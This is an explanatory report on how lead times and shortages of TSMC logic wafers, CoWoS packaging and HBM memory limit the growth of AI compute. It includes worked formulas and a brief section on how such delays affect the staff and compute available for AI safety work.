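# How supply lead times limit the growth of AI compute and AI safety capacity

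## Lead times and why they matter when demand grows fast

An AI data centre is a building full of computers that train and run AI models. Most of its computing power (compute) comes from accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the largest designers of accelerators, with Nvidia well ahead. All four rely on the chip factories (fabs) of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

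Shortages of logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging have held back accelerator production since 2023, according to *AI Chip Components*, a data set from the research institute Epoch AI. TSMC makes the logic wafers, which are processed silicon discs that yield the calculating part of the chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, which is ordinary working memory (DRAM) stacked beside the logic to supply data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory into one device, and TSMC dominates that step too, with a process it calls CoWoS. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90% and the leading accelerator firm's share of its own market at about 86%, both from industry estimates as of July 2026. Earlier in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest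 circuits.

Accelerators also need network switches, storage, cooling, power equipment and ordinary processors (CPUs) to direct the work. CPUs can compete with accelerators for the same fabs. In July, TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own, was raising demand for CPUs as well as accelerators, and that nearly all CPU designers were TSMC customers.

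### What a lead time contains

A lead time is the time from the decision to buy something to its delivery. Defence analysts break lead times down more carefully than most, because US budget documents give dates for each stage of a missile order. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Park divides lead time into three parts. Contracting time runs from when Congress provides the money to the signing of a contract. Production time runs from the contract to the first delivery. The third part runs from the first delivery to the last.

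Park uses the example of the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, in the 2027 budget. It takes 6 months to reach a contract, 36 more to deliver the first missile and another 11 to deliver the last, for a total of 53 months. People often quote only the middle stage, which here would leave out 17 months. For instance, CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives a range of 25 to 51 months for high-end missiles, which covers only manufacturing.

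The same caution applies to chips. Epoch AI assumes in its model that an accelerator uses up its logic wafer 12 weeks before its sale, and its packaging and HBM 8 weeks before. The 12-week figure is a modelling assumption for a chip that already has a place on a running line, so a customer at the back of a queue waits longer. Park likewise notes that missile production takes longer when orders exceed what the contractor can build, or when the contractor schedules other customers' deliveries in between.

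On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in April, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, or three to five years in all. If the manufacturing technology is also new, it has to be developed first, and in July he put the whole path from development to high-volume output at five to seven years. Announced schedules can look shorter because companies may announce a project some time after deciding on it, and because volume production starts before the ramp is complete. For example, 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* that in October 2026 TSMC announced an extra fab in Tainan for its 3-nanometre process, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years later.

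Manufacturers have options between making buyers wait for a unit and building a new line. A plant can surge, temporarily raising output to meet a crisis, short of mobilising the civilian economy. The Pentagon's budget papers list three production rates for each weapon: the minimum that keeps the line alive, an economical rate of one eight-hour shift five days a week, and a maximum with several shifts on existing tools. Reaching the maximum still requires hiring people and clearing shortages among suppliers, and CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Inventories*, from January 2023, allowed one to two years for this. Capacity, the most a plant could produce, is therefore a poor guide to what it will deliver next quarter. TSMC has been using another option, converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work while it builds new fabs.

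### What growth does during the wait

If demand stands still, a long lead time is mostly a nuisance. The buyer orders early and gets the right amount late. Growth changes this. Suppose demand multiplies by a factor *g* each year, and a buyer places an order sized to today's demand that arrives *L* years later. By then demand has multiplied by

*g*^*L*

and the order falls short by that factor. Assume that demand doubles every year. With a lead time of 12 weeks (0.23 of a year), the factor is 2^0.23, or about 1.2, and a slightly bigger order next time will cover the gap. With a lead time of three years it is 2^3, or 8. The new fab opens with an eighth of what its customers want from it.

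The example uses doubling because it is a round number, but actual growth has, if anything, been faster. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown since 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a slightly higher figure for the industry, about threefold a year, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones over three years.

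| Growth per year | 12 weeks | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.5× | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

These growth rates measure what suppliers sold or built, which in a shortage is less than buyers wanted, so demand could be growing faster. But they also measure computing power rather than the number of chips, which grows more slowly when newer chips do more. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's accelerator, the TPU, rose by about 65% in number between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their computing power doubled. A fab that serves a 2.5-fold rise in compute therefore does not need 2.5 times the wafers. The formula holds either way, but *g* has to be the growth rate of whatever the production line makes.

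Buyers partly allow for lead times by ordering for the demand they expect on delivery day. But if a buyer plans for demand to grow by a factor of *f* a year and it grows by *g* instead, an order with a lead time of *L* years will be too large or too small by a factor of (*g*/*f*)^*L*. Amodei gave Patel this kind of risk as his reason for not buying more compute for Anthropic. He said a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so he had to decide early in 2026 what to have in 2027. Revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Fivefold growth would bring it to $250 billion, and a buyer who had ordered for tenfold growth would have four times as much compute as it needed. Amodei said that even $800 billion of revenue would not save a company that had committed to $1 trillion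 a year of compute. He therefore buys for less than the full trend and accepts that he may have to turn customers away.

Amodei was defending his own company's spending against a sceptical interviewer, and other developers have made bolder bets, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on him. Suppliers face the same problem. In *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (Gerton, 2026), Mark Cancian of CSIS said missile makers fear building plants only to find two years later "that the contracts dry up". When a cautious buyer trims its forecast and the supplier then trims the buyer's order, the new line is too small even if nobody has misjudged the technology. Long contracts ease this by moving some of the risk from the supplier to the buyer, which is why CSIS recommended them for munitions in 2023.

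### Restoring a stock

Growth is one problem. A second arises when someone has used up a stock and wants it back. The time to restore it is

*T* = *W* + *R* / (*p* − *u*)

where *W* is the wait until new deliveries begin, *R* is the shortfall that remains at that point, *p* is the delivery rate and *u* is the rate at which ordinary use keeps drawing the stock down. The difference *p* − *u* is the net delivery rate. CSIS used this method in 2023 to estimate how long the United States would need to replace what it had sent to Ukraine: it added the manufacturing lead time to the production time, after subtracting from production the rounds that troops fire in training.

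In a simple example, a stock is 600 units short, ordinary use takes 100 units a year, and a production line will deliver 300 a year after a two-year wait. The shortfall grows to 800 during the wait. The line then reduces it by a net 200 a year, so recovery takes another four years, or six in total. If the buyer doubles the line's output to 600 a year, the net rate rises to 500 and the total falls to 3.6 years. Halving the wait instead reduces the total to 4.5 years. A faster line helps more than an earlier start in this example, but an earlier start would help more if the shortfall were small and the wait long.

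Subtracting *u* from *p* matters most when the two are close. In January 2023 American factories were making 3,250 standard 155 mm artillery shells a month, and CSIS judged that training probably consumed about as many. The net rate was therefore near zero, so the stock could not recover until output rose.

### The binding constraint

Both formulas treat the product on order as a single item, but an accelerator needs logic, packaging and memory together. The scarcest of these inputs, which economists call the binding constraint, limits how many accelerators can be made. While it is short, more of the other inputs won't increase output. The numbers below are invented, and each column shows how many thousand accelerators a month the supply of one input would allow.

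| | Logic | Packaging | HBM | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 130 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Packaging up by half | 130 | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| HBM doubled as well | 130 | 150 | 240 | 130 |

Packaging is the first bottleneck. A 50% increase in packaging raises output by only 20%, because memory becomes the limit. Doubling memory then raises output by another 8%, at which point logic becomes the limit. Because fixing one shortage exposes the next, a buyer who deals with them one at a time adds their lead times together. Suppose extra packaging takes one year to arrive, memory two and logic three. A buyer who foresees all three shortages and orders everything at once waits three years, while one who orders each input only after it becomes the bottleneck waits six.

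Meanwhile, the plentiful inputs pile up. Epoch AI's accounts for the third quarter of 2025 include Nvidia Blackwell chips that had finished logic but no packaging or memory yet. Some unfinished stock is normal because logic comes first in the process, but a shortage at a later step would add to it.

Spending more does not always solve the problem. Akimitsu explains why with the standard result that when an input's price rises by 1%, the product's cost rises by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the total cost. If a material makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by 0.1%, but without the material, manufacturers can't make the chip at any price. His example is gallium, which costs almost nothing per chip and comes almost entirely from China.

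Sources disagree about which constraint limits AI compute as a whole, and the answer can differ by place and month. Epoch AI judges in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because investors have readily lent against Anthropic's long-term commitments. Akimitsu thinks access to electricity is starting to decide who can build, and cites a wait of about five years to connect a new generator to the US grid. In October 2026, TSMC said the limit was chips. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that the company had checked its customers' finances, construction and power supply, including by sending a team to the United States, and still found demand above what it could make, with supply likely to be tighter in 2027. This is the right kind of check because it covers whether customers could switch on the chips they order. However, TSMC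 has an interest in the result, and it made the statement on a day when Asian chip shares were falling over doubts about AI spending.

### Safety resources

Safety resources are the trained people and the compute that developers and outside bodies use to evaluate, monitor, secure and align AI systems (get them to act as their developers intend). These resources face the same delays as everything else in a data centre, but some stay useful much longer than others.

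Safety teams can stockpile some of what they need, such as test suites, monitoring software, written procedures and money. They can also stockpile spare accelerators, though these fall further behind newer chips every year. They cannot store compute, because unused accelerator hours cannot be recovered later.

A developer can reassign accelerators already running in a data centre from serving customers or training models to safety work far sooner than a new order could arrive. It can move them away from safety work just as easily. In Amodei's simplified account of the business, a company fixes its total compute in advance and the split between serving customers and research then depends on customer demand, so when demand exceeds the forecast, "research gets squeezed". Safety work that draws on the research share would also shrink unless the developer had set compute aside for it.

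Staff are the slowest part of safety capacity to expand. An engineer from a neighbouring team can take over some tasks, but specialists need training. The three parts of a lead time correspond to recruiting someone, training them until they can work alone, and filling the rest of the team. Departures replace *u* in the stock formula, so a team that loses people as fast as it trains them never makes up a shortage. During a shortage, staff can be the limit on evaluations, in which case extra accelerators will not produce more of them.

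## Accelerator packaging and logic wafers at TSMC

TSMC has run short of both logic wafers and packaging, but it can add packaging lines much faster than fabs. Its packaging capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A fab it decided to build at the end of 2023 might only now be reaching volume production.

### How CoWoS joins logic and memory

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate, which is also the order of assembly. TSMC places logic dies, the chips cut from a logic wafer, next to stacks of HBM on an interposer. The interposer is a thin layer of silicon that carries wiring. At this point many interposers still share one wafer, so the industry counts packaging capacity in wafers a month. TSMC then cuts the wafer apart and mounts each assembly on a substrate, the base that connects it to the rest of the server. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the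 AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the silicon layer is necessary because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough short connections between logic and memory for a modern accelerator.

Interposers keep getting bigger. The older version of the process, CoWoS-S, can join two logic chips and eight HBM stacks, according to the market analysts TrendForce, whose research the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 covered in *集邦：AI晶片封裝突破光罩極限 CoWoS-L穩居先進封裝主流至2028年*. Larger pieces of silicon run into physical limits, so Nvidia and AMD have moved to CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges in a larger interposer.

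Engineers measure these packages in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 8.6 square centimetres. In October 2026 TSMC said it was mass-producing five-reticle packages and developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions, as 张 reported. By area alone, a standard 300 mm wafer fits at most 16 five-reticle interposers or 5 fourteen-reticle ones. As packages grow, the number of finished accelerators therefore rises more slowly than the number of wafers processed each month, although each accelerator is also more powerful.

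Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as long on test machines as the previous generation, and its next generation, Rubin, could need seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said in July that test machines were also in short supply.

### Expanding the packaging lines

Packaging was already limiting the production of AI chips in 2023, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's quarterly data, which begin in 2024, show that the shortage was worst from late 2024 to early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. Because nearly all CoWoS goes into AI chips, there were few customers outside AI to outbid. A chip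 designer that wanted more had to take it from another AI chip designer or wait for new packaging lines.

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so every figure is an outside estimate. For past years, Epoch AI uses year-end estimates from TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki. For the end of 2026, TechSoda's consultancy note *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) cites a June TrendForce estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. In late October, Tom's Hardware cited TrendForce for a figure of "over 106,000" for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. The lower 2026 figure may be an average over the year, which would make the two consistent. In September, the bank UBS forecast a lower figure for 2027, 180,000 by the end of the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠* (2026).

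| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | TrendForce and SemiWiki, used by Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | the same |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | the same |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce, relayed by TechSoda |
| End of 2027 | 180,000 | UBS, relayed by 聯合新聞網 |
| 2027 (target) | 227,000 | TrendForce, relayed by Tom's Hardware |

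Going by the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and about 1.9-fold in both 2025 and 2026. The forecasts for 2027 imply growth of 1.4-fold to 1.75-fold.

Fairly short waits for equipment made this pace possible. In July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) put the lead time for packaging tools at seven to nine months or more. Tom's Hardware reports lead times of up to eight months for chipmaking tools, up from three to six. Tool delivery is only part of the wait, since TSMC also needs a building and time to get the line working. Still, if demand doubles every year, an order sized for demand when it was placed will be too small by a factor of 1.6 if it arrives after eight months, compared with a factor of 8 if it arrives after three years.

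Packaging also takes less money than advanced wafer processes. TSMC said on its July call that it had budgeted $60–64 billion for capital spending in 2026, with 70–80% going to advanced wafer processes and 10–20% to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined.

Other firms are taking on some of the packaging work. UBS expects ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, to raise its capacity for the chip-on-wafer step from 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 70,000 at the end of 2027, and the American firm Amkor to reach 20,000. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reported in November 2026 that the research arm of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, forecasts only 45,000 for ASE. Tom's Hardware also reports that GlobalFoundries will make interposers for TSMC in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract, but that production will ramp up only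 in the first half of 2028.

Intel offers a rival process called EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a large interposer. It should cost less, though TrendForce notes that the substrate's wiring density limits its performance. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) relays Taiwanese press estimates that capacity for Intel's newer version of EMIB will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. These estimates are thinly sourced, but even if they are right, Intel's capacity in 2027 would equal only about a tenth of TSMC's output.

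### How short packaging is now

Early in 2026, the shortage seemed to be fading. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a March analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, described CoWoS supply as tight but easing. TrendForce estimated in June that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end.

TSMC's own account was bleaker in July, when Wei told analysts that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He even welcomed Intel's process, since a customer who packages its chips with Intel can still buy the wafers from TSMC. A chief executive has little reason to welcome a competitor unless his own lines are limiting his sales, so this is better evidence of a shortage than the usual talk of strong demand. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS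 was still in short supply. In October, Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering a price rise of up to 20%, which the company had not confirmed. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, promised that month to secure enough CoWoS capacity for customers but gave no date or quantity (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

TSMC chooses to leave part of the packaging gap unfilled. Chiam and colleagues point out that it plans CoWoS around its supply of 3-nanometre wafers, because packaging lines would stand idle without wafers. Wei said in July that the bottleneck is sometimes in wafers and sometimes in packaging, and that TSMC moves money to whichever tools are short. The two shortages should therefore stay close in size.

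DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, or about 180,000 a month. If capacity climbs steadily over the year from 130,000 wafers a month to TrendForce's estimate of 227,000, it will average nearly 180,000, roughly enough to meet that demand. If it climbs only to UBS's estimate of 180,000, it will average 155,000, roughly 14% short. DIGITIMES also expects TSMC's lines to be full and some packaging of AMD and Nvidia CPUs to go to ASE and Amkor, so demand before that diversion would be higher.

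### The shortage of logic wafers

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. According to CNAS, TSMC was using about 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025 and nearly all of it by late 2025, at times exceeding 100%. Use can pass 100% because planned capacity allows time for maintenance, which TSMC has been putting off. CNAS took these figures from SemiAnalysis, where Chiam and colleagues expected effective use to pass 100% in the second half of 2026. The dates differ, but on either account TSMC has no spare 3 nm capacity.

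The jump came from several accelerator families moving to 3 nm at about the same time. Nvidia's Blackwell uses a 4 nm process, but Rubin uses 3 nm. Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 also use 3 nm, as do the CPUs and many of the network chips in the same servers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI products take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, and project a share of 86% in 2027. The rest goes to chips for phones and personal computers, which used to be the main products made at 3 nm.

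Moving to 2 nm does little to avoid the limits on wafer supply. CNAS cites a Korean press report from March 2026 that customers had booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028, and had taken all the output of a planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction began. Output can still grow despite these bookings. In October TSMC said its yearly capacity for the 2 nm family would more than double in 2027.

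Nobody outside TSMC knows how large the gap is. CNAS reports that in November 2025 Wei said demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could make. On the July 2026 call, an analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer processes was 30–50% above supply and asked whether the true figure was larger. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap very big, and in October he said it was still large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). Closing a 200% gap would take far more fabs than closing a 30% gap. The higher figure probably includes some inflated requests, as Wei suspects.

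CNAS estimates that a fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. Wei's estimate of three to five years is consistent with this, since it includes the ramp to full output. The slow part is building the clean room, the dust-free space that holds the machines, because TSMC cannot install them until it is finished. For this reason, Chiam and colleagues judged in March that TSMC could not fully meet demand for the next two years.

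TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm. Besides the extra Tainan fab due in 2028, it gave these dates in October:

| 3 nm fab | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

The Arizona building is finished and TSMC is installing tools there, slightly ahead of schedule. Until these fabs open, extra 3 nm wafers have to come from existing sites. Besides converting older tools, TSMC is raising productivity and sharing work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. It is also moving some steps of the 3 nm process to other fabs, according to Chiam and colleagues.

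Today's shortage partly reflects TSMC's low capital spending in 2023 and 2024, which CNAS found was below the 2022 level, at a time when the company was wary of overbuilding. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July and kept that figure in October. Wei said that some of the increase was inflation in tool prices, so not all of it will add capacity. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026) reports about 20 fabs under construction worldwide. TSMC is also studying sites in Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC runs it.

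Equipment supply may be the next limit. Over the six months to July, TSMC's estimate of the equipment it would need rose to 1.9 times the original figure, deputy co-chief operating officer Cliff Hou said, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. By October, Huang described equipment supply as tight, though he said TSMC had planned ahead with its suppliers.

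### What share AI takes of each input

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM memory by value for AI, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI defines advanced logic as wafers from the 3 to 5 nm processes.

Epoch AI estimated the supply of logic at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up to account for TSMC's 90% market share. It estimated the supply of packaging at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers by interpolating between the year-end estimates above. For HBM, it used the memory maker Micron's published estimates of the market's size, which gave about $31.6 billion.

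Epoch AI then worked out demand from the number of chips each designer sold, the size of the dies, the fraction of dies that work and the memory on each chip. For Nvidia and AMD, it added unsold inventory, because those chips had used components too. It also shifted each supply period back to when the components were used, allowing 16 weeks for logic instead of the 12 in its quarterly data set. It ran the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input from a range of values, and took the median.

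The estimate's weakest inputs are the chip counts, which Epoch AI infers from revenue and estimated prices, and the make-up of inventories, which companies do not disclose. The estimate also leaves out unfinished chips at Google and Amazon, so it probably understates those two companies' use slightly.

Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chips in 2025. The 90% figure for packaging is a share of capacity, and it suggests a shortage because idle lines would have lowered it. The memory figure is a share of the market, so a high value mostly shows that few others buy HBM. Evidence of a memory shortage has to come from elsewhere, such as suppliers selling out.

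Epoch AI's explorer gives the four designers a lower share of CoWoS, roughly 80–85%. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, because the explorer's figure describes the period after TSMC's expansion, while the 90% figure covers all of 2025. A share that began the year near 100% and ended it at 80–85% would average about 90%. Uncertainty about capacity could also produce a gap of this size. If TSMC's real capacity was 7% above the estimate, which is within the range for the end of 2025, a 90% share would become 84%.

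### How long outbidding can last

In its explorer, Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint than packaging in 2024 and 2025, because AI designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and other products. That works only while other buyers still have wafers to give up. If supply is fixed, AI starts with a share *s* of it and AI demand multiplies by *g* each year, then AI needs the entire supply after

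*t* = log(1/*s*) / log(*g*)

years. With demand for wafers doubling yearly, a 12% share leaves 3.1 years of growth. A 90% share leaves about eight weeks.

| Starting share | Demand 2× a year | 2.5× | 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3.1 years | 2.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 60% | 38 weeks | 29 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 85% | 12 weeks | 9 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 90% | 8 weeks | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |

The 12% figure understates how tight logic supply is, because it pools all wafers from 3 to 5 nm and counts only the accelerators of four designers. A company cannot simply move a finished 3 nm design to a 5 nm line. The 60% row therefore covers 3 nm alone and includes CPUs and network chips. AI already takes nearly 60% of those wafers, which leaves room for about nine months of growth.

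Supply also grows. If wafer supply grows by 25% a year while AI demand doubles, AI's share rises 1.6-fold a year and takes four and a half years to go from 12% to 100%. Supply growth also kept packaging from hitting the ceiling after eight weeks. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2025, so the four designers' share fell even as they used more of it.

The example also leaves out gains in compute per wafer. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and each wafer provides 25% more compute than the year before, demand for wafers only doubles each year. Larger gains would lengthen the time further.

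However, other buyers will not give up all their wafers, so AI companies will run out of room to grow sooner. If phone and computer makers keep 40% of the wafers whatever AI companies offer, an AI share that starts at 12% can keep doubling every year for only 2.3 years instead of 3.1. Long contracts have a similar effect because they can make capacity unavailable at any price until they expire.

Chiam and colleagues estimated how many more AI accelerators could be made in 2026 by moving 3 nm wafers from phones to AI. Phone makers had placed orders expecting a small rise in sales, but memory costs were raising phone prices, and sales looked more likely to fall. Phones account for 437,000 of the year's 3 nm wafers. Moving 5% of those to AI would yield about 100,000 more Rubin accelerators or 300,000 more TPU v7s. Moving 25% would yield about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s.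 TSMC could do this without building a new fab, but the extra chips would also need packaging and HBM.

### Who gets the slots

TSMC does not sell its wafers by auction. Wei said in July that the company does not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. Tom's Hardware reports increases of 5–10% for advanced wafers in 2027, with premiums for extra capacity that could raise some costs by as much as 25%. Increases of that size will not close the gap between supply and demand, which Wei calls very big, so TSMC has to ration.

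TSMC starts by discounting what customers ask for. Wei said he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Every chief executive plans to win, and the plans cannot all come true. TSMC therefore compares the orders with its own market forecast, talks to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips, and checks on their data centres. It also works with customers to balance wafers between CPUs and accelerators.

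CNAS, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of reliable demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices. This protects TSMC if AI demand collapses. But Chiam and colleagues found that AI customers had clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026, because their chips sell for more and drive most of TSMC's growth. Both accounts can be true if Apple keeps its capacity while smaller phone and computer customers lose theirs. Chen's supply-chain sources said in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated both advanced wafers and packaging, and that Amazon's chip unit had gained 3 nm capacity after expanding its designs.

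Even large customers cannot always get more capacity. TSMC reportedly refused requests for extra capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs. A large customer can still change what it makes with its existing capacity. In March 2026, when rules on exports to China were uncertain, Nvidia switched capacity from its older H200 chip to Vera Rubin, for which it had firm American orders.

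Google seems to have lost out in this process. Industry analysts cut their forecast of its 2026 chip production from four million to three million. CNAS reports that CoWoS capacity was the reason, as Google had reportedly not secured enough manufacturing capacity for its targets. The lower forecast doesn't prove that Google would otherwise have made the extra million chips, but it suggests that a customer can run short of packaging even while the total supply is growing quickly. It also doesn't mean that Google's output would fall, and in March Chiam and colleagues expected a huge increase in TPU shipments in 2026.

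DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, Google's other design partner, to need 393,000 CoWoS wafers between them in 2027. Nvidia's increase for that year is 400,000 wafers. Google is also preparing to package some TPUs with Intel, starting in 2027 according to TrendForce or in the first half of 2028 according to DIGITIMES. Wei estimates that moving the logic itself to another manufacturer would take about five years, including the time to learn the new supplier's technology, make test chips, prepare capacity and reach volume production.

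## The memory shortage since 2025

During 2025, memory replaced packaging as the accelerator input in shortest supply. Epoch AI found that the share of the world's HBM going to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon jumped in the first quarter, and that they were taking nearly all of it by the second half. Part of the jump came from new US export controls that closed the Chinese market, where Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks in December 2024 alone. American designers soon took up the supply that had gone to China, because their new chips need far more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes (GB), about twice as much as its H200.

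HBM starts out as DRAM, which also goes into phones, laptops, cars and ordinary servers. The shortage has therefore spread well beyond AI.

### How HBM is made

A memory maker etches thousands of vertical channels into a DRAM wafer and fills them with metal so signals can pass through the silicon. It grinds the wafer thin, cuts it into dies, and bonds 8 or 12 of them in a stack on top of a base die, which passes data to and from the accelerator. The finished stack goes to TSMC for packaging.

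A gigabyte of HBM takes up more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, partly because HBM's data channels and their wiring use space that could have stored data. A standard server memory module exchanges data over 64 lines, while a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, uses 2,048. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer can spoil the rest. If each layer bonds correctly 98% of the time, 85% of 8-layer stacks will work but only 78% of 12-layer ones.

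These losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that HBM needs twice as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, that its dies pass tests 80% as often, and that 78% of the stacks work. A gigabyte of HBM then needs 2 / (0.80 × 0.78), or about 3.2, times as much wafer area.

CNAS puts the real ratio at between three and four. Micron executive Manish Bhatia said in June 2026 that it was more than three and rising with each generation (S&P Global, 2026).

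Customers have started to save memory dies by using fewer layers per stack. SK Hynix said on its October earnings call that some were moving from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Twenty-four dies make two 12-layer stacks or three 8-layer stacks, so the same number of dies can supply more accelerators. Each 8-layer stack holds less memory, but the denser dies in HBM4E make up much of the difference.

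### The wafer trade-off

Suppose the industry has 100 wafers, all making ordinary DRAM, and each yields one unit of memory. If it moves 10 of them to HBM at a ratio of three to one, it gets 90 units of DRAM and 3.3 of HBM. Total output falls by 6.7%. In general, moving a fraction *m* of the wafers at a ratio of *r* to one cuts total output by

*m* × (1 − 1/*r*)

| Wafers moved to HBM | Ordinary DRAM | HBM at 3:1 | Total at 3:1 | Total at 4:1 |
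|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 3.3 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 | 85 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 77.5 |

When manufacturers switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, buyers of ordinary DRAM lose more than the drop in total memory output suggests, because the HBM goes to other buyers. If 100 wafers start out making ordinary DRAM, switching the first ten cuts its supply by 10%. Switching the third ten cuts it from 80 wafers to 70, a drop of 12.5%. New wafers can offset this, but manufacturers need three wafers of HBM to add as much memory as one wafer of ordinary DRAM.

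The trade-off also ties the price of HBM to that of ordinary DRAM. For producers to earn as much from a wafer of HBM as from a wafer of DRAM, a gigabyte of HBM has to sell for at least three times as much, plus the cost of stacking. When the price of ordinary DRAM rises, the price of HBM must rise too, or producers will gain by switching back. In March 2026, Counterpoint Research saw signs that suppliers were turning from custom HBM towards ordinary memory, according to PC Gamer's *'There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half'*. The link between the two prices may also be why the bank Macquarie expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026).

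### Prices and lead times

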